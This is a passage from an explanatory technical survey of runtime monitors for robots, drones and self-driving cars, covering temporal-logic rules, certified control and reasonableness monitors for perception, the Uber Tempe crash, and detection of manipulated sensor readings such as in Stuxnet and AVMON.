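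*mstlo* (2026), a software tool for STL, lets designers choose from several modes for handling this wait. In delayed mode, the monitor waits the full half second before returning a verdict. In eager mode, it returns one as soon as later readings can no longer change it. If the load cell reads 55 g after 0.35 seconds, the monitor can confirm the report at once. It can't reject a report early, because a heavier reading might still arrive just before the deadline. An arm moving at half a metre per second would therefore travel 25 cm before the monitor detected an empty gripper.

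A third mode returns the range of scores still possible, for which *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) gave an efficient algorithm. Suppose the load cell can read from 0 to 200 g and the highest reading after 0.3 seconds is 42 g. The final score must lie between −8 and +150. A reading of 55 g would raise the lower limit to +5, which settles the verdict, though the final score could still rise. If no reading exceeds 42 g by the deadline, the range narrows to a single score of −8.

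Engineers can also rewrite the rule to refer to the past. If the arm reported "holding" half a second ago, the load must have reached 50 g at some point since then. This doesn't make the verdict arrive sooner, but the monitor never has to handle an undecided one.

A longer deadline requires more memory. At 100 readings a second, the monitor may have to store about 50 readings for the gripper rule and about 70 for the stricter version. A one-hour deadline could require 360,000.

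A monitor also needs a convention for conditions that should eventually hold but haven't by the time the recording ends. Schirmer counts them as violated. If the power fails 0.2 seconds after the arm reports "holding", the monitor may therefore mark that report as false even though the arm had a firm grip on the part.

### A person detector on a drone

Formulas in temporal logic often rely on values that other software has calculated, but RTLola does these calculations itself. It treats incoming measurements as input streams, which are sequences of values that arrive over time, and computes output streams from them, such as an average or a converted position. This made it suitable for a DLR flight test described in *A ROS Adapter for RTLola* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025).

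The drone, a six-rotor aircraft weighing up to 15.5 kg, flew over a landing site where mannequins stood in for people. About three times a second, a neural network searched the camera images for people and drew a rectangle, or bounding box, around each one it found. Each box is a status report that a person is at that position. For independent evidence, a conventional image-processing program searched depth images from a LIDAR for compact objects, called blobs, about 20 times a second. The monitor accepted a box only if it contained a blob from the last 200 milliseconds.

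| Part of the RTLola rule | Function |
|---|---|
| Box inputs | Corner position, width and height of a box in the camera image |
| Blob inputs | Position and radius of a blob in the LIDAR image |
| Conversion | Calculates the blob's position in the camera image |
| Check | Tests whether the blob lies inside the box, with a separate copy for each blob that expires after 200 ms |
| Validate | Returns "true" if at least one of the current checks succeeds |

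The expiry time limits memory use, since the monitor has to keep blobs from only about four LIDAR images. It also limits how far the drone can move between the two measurements. At 5 metres per second, the drone covers one metre in 200 milliseconds. The team sent each box to the monitor after a short delay, so the monitor could also compare the box with blobs that arrived after the picture.

The camera and the LIDAR have different resolutions, and their fields of view overlap only partly. If a blob is at position (*a*, *b*) in the LIDAR image, the rule calculates its position (*x*, *y*) in the camera image as

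*x* = −0.01*b*³ + 1.81*b*² − 66.24*b* + 1765.75

*y* = 13.91*a* − 6627.13

The formula for *x* is curved because of the camera lens. Both formulas are valid only within a certain band of altitudes, because the two sensors look down from different points on the drone and the offset between their images changes with the distance to the ground. The rule does not take altitude as an input, so outside the band the monitor would keep comparing boxes with misplaced blobs unless another rule switched it off.

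Take a blob at *a* = 500 and *b* = 30 with a radius of 5. The formulas place it at *x* = 1137.55 and *y* = 327.87. Suppose the detector reports a person in a box that runs from 1110 to 1170 horizontally and from 300 to 380 vertically. The rule adds and subtracts the radius and compares the results with the edges:

- Horizontally, the blob runs from 1132.55 to 1142.55, which is inside the box.
- Vertically, it runs from 322.87 to 332.87, which is also inside.

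The monitor accepts the box. If the left edge were at 1135 instead of 1110, the monitor would reject it, even though most of the blob would still be inside.

The published rule has a weakness, which is that it converts the blob's position but not its radius. One step along *a* corresponds to almost 14 steps in the camera image, so a radius of 5 in the LIDAR image would become about 70 in that direction, and the blob would extend beyond the top and bottom of the box. Baumeister and colleagues plan to replace the test with a better measure, such as the overlap between the two shapes.

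### What the drone's rule cannot catch

The monitor runs a check only when the detector sends a box. If the detector misses a person, there is no report to check, even if the LIDAR shows a blob where the person is standing. Engineers could add a rule that every blob must have a box, but then every crate on the landing site would cause an alarm.

The existing rule can also fail when the detector mistakes a crate for a person. The LIDAR will detect an object there, so the monitor will accept the detection. The rule can reject a "person" that is really a shadow or a marking on the ground, because these have no height, but it does not test whether a solid object is human.

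The monitor can also reject a correct report, for example when the blob program fails to pick out a real person. It can only output "true" or "false", so it can't indicate that evidence is missing. If the LIDAR stopped working, the last blobs would expire after 200 milliseconds and the monitor would reject every box. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) discusses what such errors mean for an air taxi. A detection of someone who isn't there can prevent a landing, which is safe as long as the aircraft has somewhere else to go. Landing with an undetected person there is immediately dangerous. A filter that removes false detections therefore has to remove very few true ones. In the flight test, a rejected box still appeared on the ground station's screen, in pink instead of cyan, so an operator could look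 at the image.

Baumeister and colleagues give no error rates. They show one image in which the monitor confirmed two correct boxes and another in which it flagged a false one, and they refer to the paper by Torens and colleagues for experimental results. That paper's measurements are of a different monitor. Torens and colleagues describe twelve flights in October 2022 over a similar site with mannequins, and say that the drone's LIDAR was for another project. Their RTLola rules checked whether the drone was flying under the conditions the team had designed the person detector for: 20 to 50 metres above the ground, at no more than 10 metres per second, with the camera within 10 degrees of vertical.

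The researchers labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand. Precision, the share of detections that were correct, was 0.74 over all of these images and 0.96 over those taken within the limits. Recall, the share of people that the detector found, rose from 0.51 to 0.87. The rules improved these figures only by removing images in which the detector performed badly, so during a flight the aircraft would need some other way to look for people at those moments. The size of the improvement also depends on the mix of flights, because the team planned six of the twelve to break at least one limit, for example by flying at 80 m or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. Neither paper measures how often the LIDAR check was right.

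The 2022 campaign also included a check on mission progress. The drone had to come within 5 m of each of ten waypoints, numbered 0 to 9, and reach each one within 30 seconds of the one before. The monitor took its data from a second flight controller that did not steer the aircraft. The monitor detected that the drone took too long to reach waypoint 4 and never came within 5 m of waypoint 9. The autopilot still ended the mission there and flew home. Whether "mission completed" would have been truthful depends on how close counts as reaching a waypoint, and engineers have to decide that in advance to write the rule.

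### Connecting a monitor to a robot

Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), software that passes messages between the robot's programs, which are known as nodes. A node can publish messages on a named channel, called a topic, and any other node can subscribe to it. A node can also call a service, which means sending a request to one other node and receiving a reply.

A monitor can run as one more node. If it subscribes to topics, the monitored programs need no changes, but the monitor receives only what they publish. Some topics allow messages to get lost, so a missing reading does not always mean that a sensor failed. The person detector used a service instead of a topic. It sent each box to the monitor, then sent the box and the monitor's reply to the ground station.

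Connecting a rule's streams to the right topics by hand is tedious because the drone's autopilot alone provides more than 50 topics. Baumeister and colleagues' adapter looks up the available topics and generates the connecting code. However, it ignores variable-length lists, and a reply can contain an old value if the rule updates that value only at fixed intervals.

*Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), a study with the air-taxi company Volocopter, describes a monitor with a translation layer on each side. These layers let engineers change message formats as the aircraft's software develops, without rewriting the rules. In a test flight, the monitor sent its verdicts to the remote pilot's ground station.

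Engineers also have to decide which computer runs the monitor. According to Schirmer, a monitor on the robot's own computer has direct access to internal data and shares the robot's clock. A separate computer keeps a crash on one side from affecting the other, but the monitor can observe less and the clocks are harder to synchronise. The person detector, the blob program and the RTLola monitor all ran on the same computer, so a single fault in it could have made all three fail at once.

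### From written requirements to monitors

Safety requirements usually start as sentences, and someone has to translate them into formulas. Three NASA tools automate much of this work. FRET accepts requirements in a restricted form of English with fixed places for the condition, the component, the deadline and the required response. The gripper rule might read "whenever holding the arm shall within 500 milliseconds satisfy load >= 50". FRET converts the sentence into temporal logic and shows its interpretation so the engineer can check whether it matches what they meant.

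Ogma turns the result into a monitor in Copilot, a stream-based language like RTLola. Copilot then generates C code that uses a fixed amount of memory, which suits the small computers in aircraft and robots. Ogma can also package the monitor as a ROS node. The engineer still has to specify which message contains "load" and what unit it uses. If the sensor reports kilograms, the monitor will compare 0.063 with 50 and reject every grasp.

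### Digital twins

A digital twin is a running model of a particular machine. It receives the machine's data and can send instructions back. *Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Verification for Autonomous Mobile Robots under Uncertainty* (Betzer, Boudjadar and colleagues, 2024) describes one built for a TurtleBot3, a small two-wheeled robot with a LIDAR. The twin runs on a remote server, which has far more computing power than the robot.

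The robot works out its next movement but does not carry it out yet. It sends the planned command to the twin, together with its sensor data and two speeds. The expected speed is what the turning wheels should produce, and the actual speed is how fast the robot really moves. When the wheels slip on sand or mud, the expected speed becomes a false report. The monitors test whether

- the robot can stop before it reaches the nearest obstacle ahead,
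- the expected speed exceeds the actual speed by less than a set tolerance, and
- the LIDAR readings are valid.

If the twin approves the command, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot takes new readings and plans again. The twin can stop an unsafe movement before it begins, whereas the monitors on the drone only checked reports the detector had already made.

Betzer and colleagues report that their method reduced the difference between expected and actual speed by up to 41 percent compared with the robot's standard navigation. That figure measures how well the robot moved, not how many false speed reports the monitor caught or how many true ones it rejected.

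The speed rule also misses a robot that slides down a ramp faster than its wheels turn, because it sets only an upper limit on the expected speed minus the actual speed. The evidence isn't fully independent, because the robot uses the same LIDAR to measure the distance to obstacles and to build the map on which it locates itself to estimate its actual speed. Dust in front of the LIDAR could distort both values, so the separate check on the readings is important. The approval step takes time, and the robot needs a safe default, such as stopping, for when the connection fails.

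### Limits of rules

A monitor can check only the rules that someone has thought to write. The gripper rule covers an empty gripper because its author expected that failure. If the arm picks up the wrong part and that part weighs 60 g, the trace still satisfies the rule. A rule also cannot use quantities that are missing from the trace. Schirmer adds that no single rule language covers every type of property, and that few engineers learn these languages in their training.

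Late messages can cause errors in this kind of monitor, as they did in the rover's. If the load cell reads 63 g at 0.4 seconds but the message arrives at 0.6 seconds, the monitor may already have rejected a true report. *Online Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties for Imprecise Signals* includes an algorithm for readings that arrive out of order.

A rule also has to leave enough room for the response. Schirmer simulated a cargo gyrocopter, an aircraft with a freely turning rotor. The gyrocopter shut off its engine when a monitor detected that it had crossed a virtual boundary. The plan allowed 1,200 metres for it to come down, but in winds of 12.4 metres per second, some simulated flights drifted farther. The monitor had detected the crossing as intended, so the remedy was a wider safety margin or a ban on flying in such winds.

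Limits on memory and computing time restrict which quantities a rule can use. A monitor can update an average by storing only a sum and a count. An exact median generally requires storing every value, and a fast sensor can produce more values than fit in memory. RTLola's tools therefore calculate an upper limit on the memory a monitor will need before it runs. For aircraft that also need guaranteed response times, *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2020) translates the rules into a circuit on a programmable chip, where separate parts of a rule can run in parallel.

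## How can a monitor check what a perception system says it sees?

A self-driving car's report of a clear lane ahead is an interpretation of sensor readings, because no sensor measures whether a lane is clear. A camera records brightness and colour, and a LIDAR records the distance to whatever reflects its laser. Perception software has to work out whether each reading comes from the road, a lorry or falling snow. Engineers use machine learning for this because nobody can define exactly which images show a clear lane, which also makes it hard to write a rule that tests the report.

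Perception errors are also common. In *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues cite a study of nearly 160,000 disengagements, which are cases where a self-driving system stopped driving or a person took over. Perception errors directly caused 21 percent of them, and most of these were errors in detecting objects.

Researchers at MIT developed two early approaches to this problem between 2018 and 2021. In certified control, the driving software has to submit sensor readings that support its report. Reasonableness monitors test whether the report makes sense, using rules about how people, vehicles and objects behave.

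### Why a simpler perception system is not enough

Chow, Richmond and colleagues explain in *Certified Control* why it is difficult to give the monitor a small perception system of its own, which is an obvious solution. They want the monitor to prevent collisions across a wide range of normal conditions, which they call soundness and which requires few missed detections. They also want it to intervene only when there is real danger, so that it raises few false alarms, and they call this honesty. The monitor must also be simple enough for engineers to verify its code, since otherwise it adds little confidence.

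These aims conflict when it snows. Snowflakes reflect laser light, so a LIDAR detects many nearby points even on an empty road. If a simple monitor brakes when 10 percent of the points are close, it will miss a motorcycle that covers less than 10 percent of the view. A lower limit would catch the motorcycle, but snow would then stop the car on an empty road. Filtering out the snow first would help but would add the kind of complex software the monitor needs to avoid.

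### Making the controller supply the evidence

Certified control leaves the difficult perception work to the car's main software, the controller. When the controller proposes an action, such as driving on at the current speed, it must also send the monitor a certificate containing the action, selected sensor readings and, where needed, the controller's interpretation of them. The monitor runs a few simple tests on the certificate, and blocks or replaces the action if any test fails. Checking the readings is much easier than finding suitable ones, which may take complicated software.

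The sensor signs each reading with a code that the monitor can verify and the controller can't forge. The controller therefore can't invent or alter readings, but it chooses which ones to send. That choice would normally be a serious weakness, because the evidence would no longer be independent of the controller.

The tests avoid this weakness by counting only actual readings as evidence. If the laser reflects off a wall 60 m away, nothing blocked its path for 60 m. A missing reading doesn't show that the path is clear, since the controller may have removed it as snow or the sensor may have failed. If the monitor took a gap in the readings to mean empty road, the controller could hide an obstacle by leaving out its points. The monitor treats a large gap as a possible obstacle, so leaving out points can only weaken a certificate.

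### Showing that the lane is clear

Richmond (2020), in *“Certified Control” Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the LIDAR version in detail. The monitor accepts a certificate for driving straight ahead if

- every point has a valid signature and a recent timestamp,
- the points lie beyond the car's stopping distance,
- they span the full width and height of the lane, and
- they leave no gap large enough to hide an obstacle.

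The LIDAR scans in 16 horizontal rows, with thousands of points in each. The certificate must include points from every row that falls within the lane, and the horizontal gaps between points must stay below a limit. This limit is effectively an angle, so the gap it allows grows with distance. With one setting, the certificate can rule out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 m and at least 90 cm wide at 96 m, the stopping distance at 70 mph. At 96 m, it can rule out a car but not a motorcycle. A stricter limit would require more points and take longer to check.

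Suppose a mailbox 25 cm wide stands in the lane 10 m ahead, and the car is going too fast to stop in time. At that distance, the same setting allows gaps of up to about 9 cm. The monitor ignores points on the mailbox because they are too close, so there is a 25 cm gap whether or not the controller includes them. If the controller sends only points from one side of the mailbox, they don't span the lane. The monitor rejects the certificate in all of these cases.

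The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale robot car, dropping paper confetti in front of it to imitate snow. The controller filtered out the confetti, and the monitor correctly accepted the certificate. They then changed the controller so that it mistook plastic cables, standing in for fallen branches, for snow. The monitor rejected the certificate because removing the cables had left a gap. These demonstrations show the method can work but don't provide error rates.

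The monitor had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the controller and the library code it used. For the certificate, the controller selected about 70 of the more than 25,000 points in a scan. Checking the selected points took 0.6 milliseconds on a laptop, while the LIDAR produced a new scan every 50 milliseconds.

Signatures may be harder to produce in time. Richmond's fastest method took 0.65 milliseconds to sign 100 points, which is slightly more points than an average certificate needs. But the sensor has to sign points before the controller chooses which ones to use. At the same speed, signing 25,000 points one by one would take about 160 milliseconds, over three times the interval between scans. A real sensor would need faster hardware or a way to sign many points together.

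Even a valid certificate describes only shape and size. A paper bag can leave the same gap as a falling rock, so the monitor may stop the car for either. A thin horizontal obstacle, such as the arm of a parking barrier, can fall between two rows of the scan and go undetected. Signatures don't help, because the sensor itself has no reading from the obstacle.

### Checking lane lines

Lane lines are harder to certify than free space because they are defined by social convention. A LIDAR point is direct evidence of free space, but a bright pixel could belong to a lane line, a reflection or a crack in the road.

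In Chow and colleagues' lane certificate, the controller sends a signed camera image and two curves that describe the lane's edges as seen from above. The monitor first tests whether the curves are parallel and the right distance apart, which is 12 feet on a US freeway. The curves could pass this test without matching anything on the road, so the monitor also compares them with the image:

1. It picks out edges and bright areas in the image.
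2. It converts each curve from the view from above to the camera's view.
3. It makes a thin, slightly blurred template of the curve, giving more weight to the part nearest the car.
4. It slides the template across the processed image to find the best match. This must lie on the proposed line and score above a threshold.

The researchers ran the monitor on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. It caught several lane-detection errors, which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. In tests with the robot car, they put extra tape on the floor to mislead the lane detector, and the monitor rejected the bad lines every time. Each check of an openpilot certificate took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which is too slow for production, but the researchers expected optimisation to make it fast enough.

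The monitor also rejected some lines for lack of visible evidence. In one recording, the right-hand line was so faded that the match fell below the threshold. In others, cars queuing at a traffic light hid the lines. The researchers used fixed brightness settings because the openpilot recordings didn't contain the image-specific settings that the controller could send. They suggest combining evidence from several images so that the monitor still accepts a line while a passing car hides it.

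Detecting a lane line that isn't there can be more dangerous than missing a real one. Chow and colleagues describe a video in which a Tesla on Autopilot nearly hit a concrete barrier, presumably because the car mistook a band of sunlight on the barrier for a lane line. The lines inferred from one image of this incident failed the geometric test, but a band of sunlight at a different angle might have passed both tests.

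The researchers therefore added LIDAR points to the certificate, which let the monitor test whether the line was on the ground. They imitated the barrier by sticking one strip of tape to the floor and another to a raised platform. The two strips looked like a normal lane in the camera image, but the monitor rejected them because they were at different heights. However, the monitor relied on the controller for the position of the ground. If that position was wrong, the monitor could accept a false line or reject a true one.

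### From a clear lane to a whole scene

Guajardo and colleagues extended certified control in 2021 to check how the controller divides a scene into objects. The controller groups LIDAR points into objects and gives each object a velocity. The monitor then tests whether

- the points in each object are close enough together,
- they move at similar speeds,
- every part of the view ahead contains at least one point,
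- the points labelled as ground are at ground level, and
- every object is far enough away for the car to stop.

The tests on spacing and speed can catch a controller that merges a pedestrian with a nearby car, but not one that splits one object into several. They can also fail when a surface is almost edge-on to the sensor, because neighbouring points on it may be far apart.

Open sky reflects no laser light, so the certificate has to represent it as points at infinite distance. This makes the presence rule less secure, because a very dark or mirror-like surface may also return no light. If the sensor records a black car as infinitely far away, the monitor will accept a signed reading that is wrong.

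### Testing a report against common sense

Gilpin (2018) proposed in *Reasonableness Monitors* that each part of a machine should be able to explain the behaviour of the parts it works with. If a part can't find an explanation, there may have been a failure or tampering. *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020) turned this idea into working monitors that test a perception system's output without access to its internal workings, which may be secret or too complex to interpret.

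Suppose a perception system reports that a street light is crossing the road. The monitor would check this as follows:

1. It splits the sentence into an actor ("street light"), an action ("crosses") and an object ("the road").
2. It looks up the verb in ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and matches it to one of a few basic actions, in this case "move".
3. It uses ConceptNet again to put the street light in a broad category, such as person, animal, plant, vehicle or object. The street light should count as an object.
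4. It applies the rule that only people, animals and vehicles can move by themselves.

A street light crossing the road breaks this rule, so the monitor flags the report as unreasonable, with the explanation that an object of this kind can't move on its own. The explanation helps an engineer see which part of the report to question. Something may well be crossing the road, such as a tall pedestrian mislabeled as a street light, so a car shouldn't ignore the object.

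Context can change the monitor's verdict. In Gilpin's example, a mailbox can't cross a street, but in a hurricane it can, because the wind can push it. The same rule would accept a street light crossing the road in a hurricane, since the category "object" doesn't distinguish things that are bolted down from things that aren't.

### How accurate and convincing were the verdicts?

Gilpin and Kagal (2019), in *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines*, tested the method on 100 scene descriptions, half of them reasonable. The monitor judged 82 correctly. According to Gilpin's thesis, it rejected ten reasonable descriptions and accepted eight unreasonable ones. Faulty or missing facts in ConceptNet caused 14 of these 18 errors, and the program that splits sentences into parts caused the other four.

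In one case, the monitor accepted a report that a hamburger was crossing the street. ConceptNet listed a hamburger as a kind of food and wrongly listed food as a kind of animal, so the monitor validly inferred from a false fact that a hamburger could walk.

A second test covered a car's planned actions in 24 cases, which combined four traffic light states, three movements, and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. The monitor judged every case correctly, but Gilpin and Kagal note that the rules only had to cover a small, fixed set of combinations. They wrote the cases for both tests themselves, so neither test measures how the monitor performs on the output of a real perception system.

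They also asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for paid tasks, to rate 40 explanations from 1 (not convincing) to 5 (very convincing). The average rating was 3.94, which suggests that people found the explanations fairly convincing. It doesn't show that people could use the explanations to tell correct verdicts from wrong ones.

### Settling disagreements between subsystems

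A car has several subsystems, and their reports can conflict. Gilpin's larger design, called anomaly detection through explanations, puts a reasonableness monitor around each subsystem. The monitors output their verdicts and reasons as short statements in a common format, such as "object, has size, large". A program called the synthesiser compares these statements and decides which subsystem to trust.

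The synthesiser uses a list of priorities, with passenger safety first, followed by how safe the passenger feels, comfort and efficiency. Gilpin implemented only the first. A passenger counts as safe if the car keeps a steady speed and direction and no threat is present. The definition of a threat is

threat = moving *and* near the car *and* large.

When one subsystem reports a threat, the synthesiser gives that report more weight than a conflicting one. But the definition of a threat has an obvious gap, because it excludes stationary objects. The overturned truck in the PerSyS experiment would not have counted as a threat, even though it blocked the car's lane.

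### The Uber crash

Gilpin tested the design on a reconstruction of a fatal crash. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists how the car then classified her:

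| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (LIDAR) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (LIDAR) | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (LIDAR) | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other (LIDAR) | Alternating between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (LIDAR) | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (LIDAR) | Along the next lane |
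| 1.5 | Unknown (LIDAR) | Not moving, partly in the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore treated the woman as stationary, or as traffic moving along the next lane, although she was walking into the car's path. It reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

By 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software had determined that a collision was imminent, but it was designed to rely on the human operator at that point. According to the NTSB, video showed that she had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. Uber had also set Volvo's emergency braking to stay off while Uber's software was driving.

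Gilpin and her colleagues recreated the crash in CARLA, a driving simulator. CARLA couldn't simulate a pedestrian with a bicycle, so Gilpin adjusted the LIDAR data to allow for the bicycle's length. She represented the output of the vision system as labels that changed between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. The monitors and the synthesiser then produced these results:

- The vision monitor called the labels unreasonable because one object can't be all three, and recommended giving them less weight.
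- The LIDAR monitor accepted the report of a large moving object and recommended avoiding it.
- The monitor for the brakes, steering and power found that the car was moving fast in a straight line, and recommended continuing.
- The synthesiser found that the LIDAR object was a threat, and recommended veering and slowing down.

Unlike this reconstruction, the NTSB's timeline attributes the changing labels to the LIDAR, which Gilpin's synthesiser trusted. Gilpin worked from a preliminary report, and the passage she quotes doesn't specify which sensor produced the labels. In the real car, the software also repeatedly predicted that the woman would stay where she was. If the LIDAR monitor had received that prediction, the object would not have counted as moving or as a threat. The reconstruction therefore shows how the synthesiser would respond to a reliable LIDAR report, but not that it would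 have prevented the crash.

The changing labels could still have been a warning. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and restricted how quickly the braking force could build up. Within those limits, a car travelling at 45 mph needs about 42 m to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. A monitor that responded when the labels began to alternate, 3.8 seconds before the impact, would have had enough time to stop the car.

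However, labels may also change often in safe traffic, and a monitor that braked at every change could cause accidents. Uber was already worried about false alarms, so when its software detected an emergency, it held back planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. With this delay, the car would have needed a warning at least 3.1 seconds before the impact.

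Guajardo and colleagues simulated a similar scene, with a bicycle crossing in front of the car. The controller correctly identified the bicycle as a separate object, but the monitor rejected the certificate because the bicycle was too close for the car's speed. This test doesn't depend on whether the object is labeled "bicycle" or "vehicle", so it might have helped in Tempe, as long as the LIDAR readings were correct.

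Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when predicting its path. According to Uber, the new version would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019).

### Errors inserted into driving data

Gilpin also ran a larger test on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore in which each object has a label and a size. The published labels contain few mistakes, so she randomly chose about half of the objects in each frame and gave each one a wrong label or changed its size by up to two standard deviations. The test covered 18,538 labelled objects, and the table gives the average results of ten runs.

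| Method | Correct | False alarms | Missed detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every subsystem error | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Always prefer one subsystem | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Use the safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

The safety priority reduced both false alarms and missed errors. Each row of the results adds up to 100 percent, so the figures appear to be shares of all objects. If half of the objects contained errors, the best method raised a false alarm on nearly 10 percent of the correct objects and missed just over 3 percent of the altered ones. At the same rates, if only 1 percent of objects contained errors, about one alarm in 11 would be correct.

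The inserted errors were also unlike many real ones. Gilpin changed objects separately in single frames, while the Uber car misjudged the same pedestrian for several seconds. In one example, the monitor flagged a pedestrian mislabelled "traffic cone" because the object was too tall. A wrong label would be harder to catch if it named something of similar height and width.

The explanation for the cone also ended with a decision to ignore objects on the right. The monitor had correctly identified the label as false, but a car that followed this decision would have ignored a real person. Gilpin argues elsewhere in the thesis that a vision system that mislabels an object can still be right about where it is. The car should therefore keep the detection even when it rejects the label.

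### True reports that fail and false reports that pass

Both approaches depend on choices people make in advance. In certified control, designers set the lane width, the largest allowed gap and the threshold for matching a lane line. Gilpin chose the basic actions and categories for scene descriptions, and took the driving rules from the Massachusetts driver's manual. A program found 221 possible rules by looking for words such as "if" and "because", and she reduced these to 90. Some still need local exceptions. For example, Massachusetts allows right turns at a red light, but not at most junctions in greater Boston. More recent monitors use language models to judge unusual scenes, so engineers don't have to list every rule.

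A true report can break any of these rules. If a lorry carries a street light across a junction, the monitor will flag the true report that the street light is moving as unreasonable unless the report also mentions the lorry. If a lane line is real but faded, the certificate fails. The car's response then matters, because braking suddenly on a motorway can be dangerous. Handing control to a person is also risky, because people lose concentration when they supervise a machine for a long time.

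A false report can also pass if it is plausible. During roadworks, old lane markings may still be visible beside the new ones. The old markings are parallel, the right distance apart and on the ground, so a certificate for the old lane could pass every test. A reasonableness monitor would accept a report that a pedestrian is waiting on the pavement even if she has already stepped into the road, because both situations are normal.

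The approaches differ most when the perception system leaves an object out of its report. Guajardo and colleagues point out that reasonableness monitors don't detect such omissions. The rule for the drone's person detector had the same weakness. PerSyS can detect an omission only if another module has listed the object. A certificate, however, can reveal the omission even if every module has missed the object, because the monitor requires readings from beyond the object and the LIDAR can't supply them.

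## How do monitors detect a report that someone has manipulated?

Most of the errors described so far were accidents. A drifting sensor produces wrong values whether or not a monitor is checking it, so engineers can measure how often such errors occur and set the monitor's threshold accordingly. Someone who manipulates a report can choose false values that look normal, and may know how the monitor works. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a study of monitors for mobile phone networks, points out that, unlike random errors, an adversary's errors have no rate from which engineers can calculate a risk.

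### Stuxnet and the path of the evidence

The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010. It infected the controllers that ran the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, and damaged the centrifuges by changing their speed. Meanwhile, the operators' screens showed recorded readings from normal operation.

The recorded values came from the plant itself, so they would have passed a check on the permitted range or a comparison with the plant's past behaviour. Extra screens would not have helped if they took their data from the same infected controllers. Independent evidence had to arrive by a path that the worm did not control, such as a wire from a vibration sensor to a separate instrument. At Three Mile Island, the thermometer on the drain pipe provided this kind of evidence.

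In a replay attack, an attacker replaces live readings with old ones. A monitor can detect this by making a small change to the system that an outsider can't predict and checking whether the readings reflect it. For example, it might briefly slow a pump and look for a drop in flow, which an old recording would not contain. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) cites earlier work on this method, but shows that such test signals add no protection against the strongest attacker in its model, who knows how the system works and what state it is in at every moment.

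### Tying motion to commands

A physical invariant is a relationship that must hold as long as the machine obeys the laws of motion. For a car, the speed and steering angle determine how quickly the heading changes. If a car with 2.7 metres between its axles travels at 10 metres per second with its front wheels turned 5 degrees, its heading should change by about 18.5 degrees per second, according to the standard simplified model of a car. If the compass shows a constant heading, then the compass, speed or steering reading must be wrong, or the car is skidding.

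The monitor predicts the next reading from the last state and the commands, then tests the residual, which is the difference between the predicted and reported readings. This makes manipulation harder to hide, because the false values have to fit the machine's motion over time. Pasqualetti and colleagues found that monitors that check each moment separately are much easier to evade.

The test is reliable only if the model is accurate, the monitor receives the true commands and nobody has tampered with the monitor. The model's accuracy is usually the problem. If its predictions are often wrong by several metres in normal driving, the threshold has to be set above those errors, so the monitor can miss a false position that is wrong by a similar distance.

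### AVMON

Abdo, Bin Malek and colleagues (2024), in *AVMON*, describe a monitor designed to reduce these prediction errors. It starts from an extended Kalman filter, a version of the Kalman filter for machines that turn and accelerate. The filter treats curved motion as a series of short straight steps, so its predictions are worst in sharp turns. The researchers improved it in two ways before the vehicle set off:

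- A search program tried many combinations of the filter's settings and kept the ones that best matched recorded drives.
- A neural network learned to predict the error that the filter would still make, for example in a bend or in wind.

During the drive, AVMON subtracts the filter's predicted position and the network's predicted error from each sensor reading. If the filter predicts a position of 20.0 m, the sensor reports 21.5 m and the network predicts an error of 1.3 m in this bend, only 0.2 m remains unexplained. The table shows the difference between predicted and measured positions on two tracks.

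| Version | Closed loop: average | Closed loop: largest | Straight track: average | Straight track: largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 1.77 m | 8.92 m | 0.08 m | 0.16 m |
| Filter with tuned settings | 1.06 m | 6.46 m | 0.04 m | 0.08 m |
| Tuned filter and neural network | 0.16 m | 0.49 m | 0.03 m | 0.05 m |

On the closed loop, a monitor that judged each residual separately would need a threshold of about nine metres to avoid false alarms with the filter alone, but only about half a metre with the full version. The improvement hardly matters on the straight track.

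AVMON's change detector compares each new residual with the pattern of earlier ones, giving the most weight to recent values, and raises an alarm when the resulting score passes a threshold. It uses the pattern because a gust of wind or a sudden stop can briefly cause a large residual. This assumes that manipulation changes the pattern in a way that brief disturbances do not. The score doesn't show why the pattern changed, so a heavy new load might look the same as a false sensor reading.

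The researchers tested AVMON on a radio-controlled model car and on a simulated drone flown by real autopilot hardware. They used software to alter the sensors' output before the readings reached the control program. On the drone, AVMON detected every manipulation of the satellite position, motion sensor and gyroscope readings, after 0.2 seconds on average.

The researchers also compared AVMON with SAVIOR, an earlier monitor that combines an extended Kalman filter with a cumulative-sum test. When they added a constant offset to a ground vehicle's position, AVMON detected it in all three ranges tested, including offsets under a metre, while SAVIOR detected only offsets over five metres. Across their scenarios, AVMON raised the alarm 0.6 seconds sooner on average.

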